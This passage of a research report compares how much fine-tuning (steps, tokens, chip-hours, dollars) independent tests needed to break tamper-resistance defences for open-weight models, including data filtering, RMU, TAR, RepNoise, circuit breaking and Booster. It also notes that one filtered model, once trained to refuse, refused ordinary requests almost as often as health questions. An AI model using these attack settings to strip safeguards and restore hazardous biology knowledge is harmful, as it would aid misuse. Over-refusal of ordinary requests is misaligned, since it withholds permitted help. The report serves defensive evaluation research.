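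### Applying the earlier checks

O'Brien and colleagues say they made their attacks as strong as they could, and warn that other attacks would probably work better. But they report results at only one learning rate, and their description of the main attack does not mention a warm-up. When they attacked related models, whose training data included deliberately false biology, a warm-up stabilised the training and made the attack slightly more successful.

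Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning may also have weakened half the runs, since an attacker would normally choose a higher rate for LoRA. Averaging the four runs could make the models look more resistant than they were under the better method. Two runs of each kind give little evidence about the worst case over random seeds.

O'Brien and colleagues tried the attack with the forget set alone, WikiText alone, and a mixture of the two, but the mixture did not improve it.

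The choice of circuit breaking as the rival defence is also open to question. They picked it because they believed Che and colleagues had found it to be the most tamper-resistant method. But in that study, RMU withstood the best tampering attack better than circuit breaking did. Filtering's wide margin over circuit breaking therefore does not show that it would beat RMU by as much.

These gaps matter less for filtering than they did for TAR, whose resistance depended heavily on the first steps of an attack. Nobody trained the filtered models to resist attacks. They would probably learn in fewer steps with a better learning rate, but the basic explanation would not change.

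All these attacks came from the team that built the defence. The team released its models and invited outsiders to test them, and one run takes less than a day on two GPUs. Yet as of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published an attack on them.

The closest thing is a run made for another purpose in *Bergson* (2026), which presents software that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Bergson* fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the forget set, using LoRA and a short warm-up. The settings imply about 1,000 steps. The paper does not report how much WMDP-Bio accuracy the model gained, but it does examine which tokens influenced the model most. Removing the most influential tenth and retraining raised the loss on the paper's biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. An attacker with well-chosen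 text might therefore need far fewer than 300 million tokens.

### Other groups' tests of the method

Two groups have tested filtering on their own models, using medicine as a proxy for hazardous biology. Both tuned the attacker's learning rate separately for each defence and found that filtering whole documents offered much less protection than O'Brien and colleagues had reported.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on medical papers from the PubMed database until their loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that point as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU. O'Brien and colleagues had claimed that filtering had an advantage of more than ten times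 over defences added after training.

Rathi and Radford did much better by filtering individual tokens. Their method replaces each medical word or phrase with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the document. Models trained this way needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. A filter that only removes whole documents lets through the few medical sentences that can appear in documents mostly about other subjects.

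*DETER* repeats the comparison with models of about one billion parameters and adds its own method, which combines document filtering with suppression during training.

| Defence | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

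Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, but 2.09 million tokens is still less than 1% of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used. Document filtering alone failed after about one three-thousandth of that amount. Those models were smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' and had been trained on less text, but the gap is still roughly a hundredfold as a share of the original training data.

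The results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Loss on PubMed text can fall quickly as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, before it has learned many of the facts needed to answer WMDP-Bio questions. The studies also used different targets. The two later ones compared the attacked model with an unfiltered model before any fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model the same extra training. Both later studies also used document filtering as a baseline for their own methods, so their researchers had some interest in it performing poorly. Still, the two studies show that "resists 300 million tokens" is not a general property of filtered models, because the number depends on what testers measure and how well they tune the attack.

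The effects of filtering have also proved reversible in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models by the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins. Leaving viral sequences out of the training data lowered the correlation by 0.116. After further training on those sequences, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one. This is consistent with filtering removing knowledge without making it harder to learn later.

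### The contrary result for gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a milder form of filtering on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company screened the training data for hazardous biosecurity content and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test the effect, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut this way. It first trained both models not to refuse. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability, so the cut had no substantial effect.

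Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details. An important one is how much data is removed. If halving a dataset cuts the number of documents that mention a fact from 40 to 20, the remaining 20 may still be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of OpenAI's screening for hazardous content, because Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini went through the same screening. The two models may differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology.

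Wallace and colleagues think it could be a benefit if gpt-oss already knows as much biology as its general ability would predict, because an attacker may then not gain much quickly by training it on more biology text. That may be true, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted the model to know less biology.

Their own attack also differed from any that the models in *Deep Ignorance* have faced. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and let it search the web. They assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. Refusals fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability, and scores rose on many biology tests, but the model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Web access matters particularly for filtered models because it lets them look up what their training data left out.

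### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to protect much less against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for 1,218 steps. One of the models had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. On average, this model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning, but they were considerably easier to break with a prompt full of examples.

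O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the model needs to learn. Technical knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Being insulting or going along with a request doesn't require rare facts, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text or a handful of examples, as the attacks of 2023 showed. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and caution that the two models were small.

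Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering training data can work for whole fields of science or engineering but has been less effective for narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work where dangerous and useful skills overlap heavily, as in cybersecurity, where much of what a defender must know also helps an attacker.

Filtering can also make it harder to add refusals afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model with token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This model may have learned to recognise words that were missing from its training. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered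 one at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer who filters out a whole field may struggle to make the model refuse only the dangerous part.

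## How many steps and how much compute each defence withstood

Rosati and colleagues call a defence viable if breaking it takes more training steps than an attacker has the time or computing power to run. To judge that, readers need to know how many steps it takes to break the defence and how much time and computing power those steps use, but published tests rarely report both.

### Where each defence broke

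The table gives the smallest budget that broke each defence in an independent test. "No figure found" means that this report found no budget stated by the developers, though they may have stated one. "Not measured" means that nobody appears to have run the test.

| Defence | Budget the developers claimed | Independent test broke it at | Batch size | Attack data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
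| RepNoise | 10,000 examples (2,500 steps) | About 50 steps | 64 | 100 harmless examples | Harmful answers largely returned | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR | 5,000 steps in 2024, 500 in 2025 | 1,000 steps | 32 | Forget set | WMDP-Bio from 28% to over 60% (undefended: 71%) | Qi and colleagues |
| RMU | No figure found | 30 steps | 1 | 10 retain-set passages | WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 61.6% (undefended: 64.4%) | Łucki and colleagues |
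| Circuit breaking | No figure found | 50 steps or fewer | Up to 64 | Several, including harmless text | WMDP-Bio from 26% to 66% (undefended: 70%) | Che and colleagues |
| SEAM | No figure found | 0 steps | None | None | Harmful answers from 2% to 73% (undefended: 85%) | Kuo and colleagues |
| Booster | No figure found | Between 16 and 1,024 steps | 16 | 1,350 harmful examples | StrongREJECT of at least 0.82 | Hossain and colleagues |
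| Data filtering | 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | None |

Most of these figures are upper limits on what an attack needs, because testers usually fixed the length of a run and measured the model only at the end. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some runs by Qi and colleagues lasted much longer than success required. TAR's own developers recovered 68% on WMDP-Bio with a 500-step LoRA attack, while attacks of at most 50 steps by Che and colleagues reached no more than 36%. These results put TAR's break point between 50 and 500 steps, although a better attack might need fewer.

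The circuit-breaking score comes from the best of six tampering attacks, not all of which were fine-tuning, so the exact number of steps is unknown. In their tests of Booster, Hossain and colleagues set the length of each run by search and do not report the smallest number of steps that worked. Against their weakened 64-step attack, Booster protected the base version of Llama 3 8B much less than it protected Qwen3-8B, lowering Llama's StrongREJECT score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

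The last row is empty because no outside group has published an attack on the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. *DETER* reports that 0.10 million tokens undid document filtering, but that figure does not belong in the row because the test used smaller models and medical text.

### The largest budgets tried

O'Brien and colleagues also compiled the largest attack settings from earlier papers that tried to extract dual-use biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The selection below adds a final column that multiplies steps by batch size. The result is an upper limit on the number of training examples processed in a single run, since a paper's longest run may not have used its largest batch.

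| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch size | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
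| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

These figures are for the longest attacks anyone ran. A defence may have failed much earlier, so they can overstate its resistance. For example, Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps, but the first 30 restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

Two entries are too low. Che and colleagues ran some attacks for 25 or 50 steps, and the figure of 500 for Tamirisa and colleagues comes from the 2025 version of the TAR paper. The 2024 version included attacks of 5,000 steps, which used 320,000 examples, twice as many as the attack on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues write that they used the largest product of steps and batch size of any related work, but this is true only if the 2024 version is excluded.

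### From steps to tokens

A step can process one short passage or hundreds of long ones, so step counts from different papers are hard to compare. The amount of text in an attack is

tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length

Each step of the attack on the filtered models used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 32,768 tokens. At that maximum, 305 million tokens would take about 9,300 steps. The reported 10,000 steps fit this total if some sequences were shorter than the limit. Two passes through 80,000 examples in batches of 16 take exactly 10,000 steps, which would make the average sequence about 1,900 tokens long.

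The attack that broke RMU took 30 steps, each on one passage of at most 1,024 tokens. It used at most 30,720 tokens in total, fewer than a single full step of the attack on the filtered models. That attack took about 330 times as many steps as the one on RMU and used about 10,000 times as many tokens.

An attack with fewer steps can use more compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that the 50-step attack on RepNoise took 3.1 to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, depending on the dataset, while the 250-step attack with 1,000 harmful examples took 8.8 × 10¹⁵. The 50-step attack needed about four times as much computation because its batches were 16 times as large.

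Some attacks take no fine-tuning steps because they don't change the weights, but they still use compute. Hossain and colleagues tested one that adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt. Each run used seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so they did not search over its settings. A defence that forced attackers to switch from fine-tuning to this method would increase the compute they need, even though the number of steps would fall to zero.

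### From tokens to chip-hours and money

A common rule of thumb for the computation in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and an attack using 305 million tokens, this gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Dividing the published operation estimates for the other attacks in the table below by the speed this implies gives a rough idea of how long they would take on similar hardware.

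| Attack | Steps | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 1,000 harmful examples | 250 | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.02 |
| RepNoise, 100 harmless instructions | About 50 | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.08 |
| TAR, forget set, batch size 32 | 1,000 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 |
| TAR, forget set, LoRA | 1,000 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 |
| TAR, forget set, gentler schedule | 1,000 | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 |
| TAR, retain set, gentler schedule | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.7 |
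| Data filtering, forget set | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 34 (reported) |

Qi and colleagues warn that their compute estimates give only the order of magnitude. Even so, the four 1,000-step attacks on TAR differ almost sixfold in computation. LoRA trains less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but it saved only about a fifth of the operations because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

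The same rule also converts an attack's compute into an estimate of how much text it processed. The gentler attack on TAR used 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which implies roughly 18 million tokens, or fewer than 300 per example. If the 5,000-step attacks in the 2024 paper used equally short examples, each processed about 90 million tokens. On that assumption, the claim for TAR covered twice as many examples as the claim for filtering, but half as many steps and less than a third as many tokens.

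The cost of each attack depends on the rental price of a chip, which varies between providers and over time. At $3 an hour, a price chosen only for illustration, the 34 chip-hours of the filtering attack would cost $102, the gentler attack on TAR about $7, and the 250-step attack on RepNoise less than 10 cents.

Casper and colleagues write that attacks of thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The cost estimate fits the filtering attack if a chip rents for less than about $2.90 an hour. "Minutes" is too short for that attack, which took about 1.7 hours per 1,000 steps on two chips, but it would be reasonable for attacks that use small batches of short examples.

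A skilled attacker could probably work faster. The attack ran at roughly 100 trillion operations per second on each chip, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion per second on each chip when they trained their models on H100s, which are similar chips. At that speed, the attack would take about six chip-hours. Two chips may not reach the efficiency of a large cluster, but 34 chip-hours is clearly not the minimum.

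The developers used far more compute than the attacker. Training one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours, and the attack took about 0.2% of that. Filtering the data took 80 chips a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, enough for 85 attacks. Developers can reuse the filtered data to train later models, though the attack is also reusable.

### What "several hundred steps" rests on

Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas in outside tests the state of the art withstood "only around several hundred steps". This compares examples with steps, which are different units. At a batch size of 64, 500 steps process 32,000 examples, so both figures could describe the same attack.

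Hossain and colleagues repeat the summary but change "examples" to "steps", which makes the gap look larger because each step processes a batch of examples. RepNoise's developers, for instance, claimed resistance to 10,000 examples, which took 2,500 steps at their batch size of 4 but would take only 157 at a batch size of 64.

Thirteen studies are cited for the estimate of several hundred steps. Some attacked models whose developers had made no claim about fine-tuning, such as the Llama 2 chat models, whose safeguards failed within about 25 steps in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite three of the studies for methods designed to resist tampering. Two of these tested defences built to resist fine-tuning, but the third, by Łucki and colleagues, mainly targeted RMU, a method intended mainly for models that a provider runs on its own computers.

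None of the three studies reports a break at several hundred steps. The defences that broke did so within about 50 steps, except TAR, which took 1,000. "Several hundred" is a fair guess at when TAR, the most resistant defence in these tests, breaks, and its developers' own 500-step LoRA attack supports that guess. "Dozens" is more accurate for the defences that left a model reasonably useful. Casper and colleagues also say "dozens", and note that methods which withstand longer fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

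O'Brien and colleagues agree closely, but their assessment is not independent support because Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers. The estimate of several hundred steps leaves out the 10,000-step result for data filtering, which the method's own developers reported.

### Adding the cost of the search

The figures so far cover one successful run, but an attacker may also need compute for failed ones. Hossain and colleagues ran searches of 40 runs each, with six possible run lengths that averaged 333 steps. A search that tried all six equally often would have taken about 13,300 steps to find the best setting, more than the entire attack on the filtered models. At 16 examples per step and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example, that is at most 437 million tokens. The real total was probably much lower, because harmful questions and answers are usually far shorter than the limit.

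Forty runs of the gentler attack on TAR would take about 95 chip-hours, or about $285 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Forty runs of the filtering attack would take 1,360 chip-hours, or about $4,100. These sums are more than many hobbyists would spend, but a small company or a criminal group could afford them.

Few attackers would need the full amount of compute, since they could stop failing runs early or start from published settings. Evaluators have to run a thorough search and repeat it on an undefended model, so testing a defence properly can take more compute than breaking it.

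Larger models need more compute per run. By the rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens would take about ten times as many operations, or roughly 345 chip-hours at the same speed. But Hossain and colleagues found no sign that larger models are harder to break. With 30 runs and 64 harmful examples, LoRA raised Llama 3 70B to 0.93 on the StrongREJECT scale, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81.

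### Whether data is the real obstacle

If compute were the only expense, a modest budget would cover an attack on any defence in the table. O'Brien and colleagues accept this about their own result, writing that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. They suggest that obtaining good training data may be the harder part.

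Li and colleagues reported spending more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert help. They add that truly hazardous material may be much harder to assemble than WMDP's relatively harmless stand-in for it. If they are right, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the 34 chip-hours.

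However, the $200,000 is a weak guide to an attacker's costs. It paid for work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 3,668 test questions that an attacker doesn't need. The biology forget set consists of 24,453 documents, mostly existing scientific papers. Its creators release it only to people who apply for access, which slows its spread. But once anyone shares such a dataset, later attackers get it for free, as they do published settings.

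Finding suitable data is also no obstacle to attacking RMU, RepNoise or TAR, since harmless or general text was enough to undo all three. Attackers need to teach the model missing facts only if its training data was filtered, so the argument that data is an obstacle applies mainly to filtered models.

For filtered models, there is little evidence on whether the need for data is a meaningful obstacle to attackers, and it is mixed. The released models still scored below the unfiltered one when the attacker had the entire forget set, so an attacker with less or worse text might recover very little. But attacks on the smaller models succeeded with far less text, and the *Bergson* result suggests that a well-chosen collection much smaller than the full set could be enough. O'Brien and colleagues say it is poorly understood how the effort put into building a dataset relates to its effect in an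 attack, and Casper and colleagues also leave open whether data is a meaningful obstacle.

An experiment that varied the amount of data while holding compute fixed would help to settle how much of an obstacle data is. A tester could attack a filtered model for 10,000 steps with the full forget set of 24,453 documents, then with a random tenth of it, and then with a random hundredth, or about 245 documents. The smaller sets would need more passes to reach 10,000 steps. Data would not be much of an obstacle if the scores rose almost as far with 245 documents as with the full set, but it would be if scores with the smaller sets levelled off early and more steps did not help.

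That would show how much text an attack needs, but not how hard that text is to find. To measure this, testers could ask people with no training in the field to assemble their own collections on a fixed budget, and record the hours and money they spend. The subject should be harmless, such as a branch of medicine, and one that a developer has filtered out in the same way. Testers would also have to tune the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each collection. Otherwise, a small collection could appear to fail only because the settings suited a large one.
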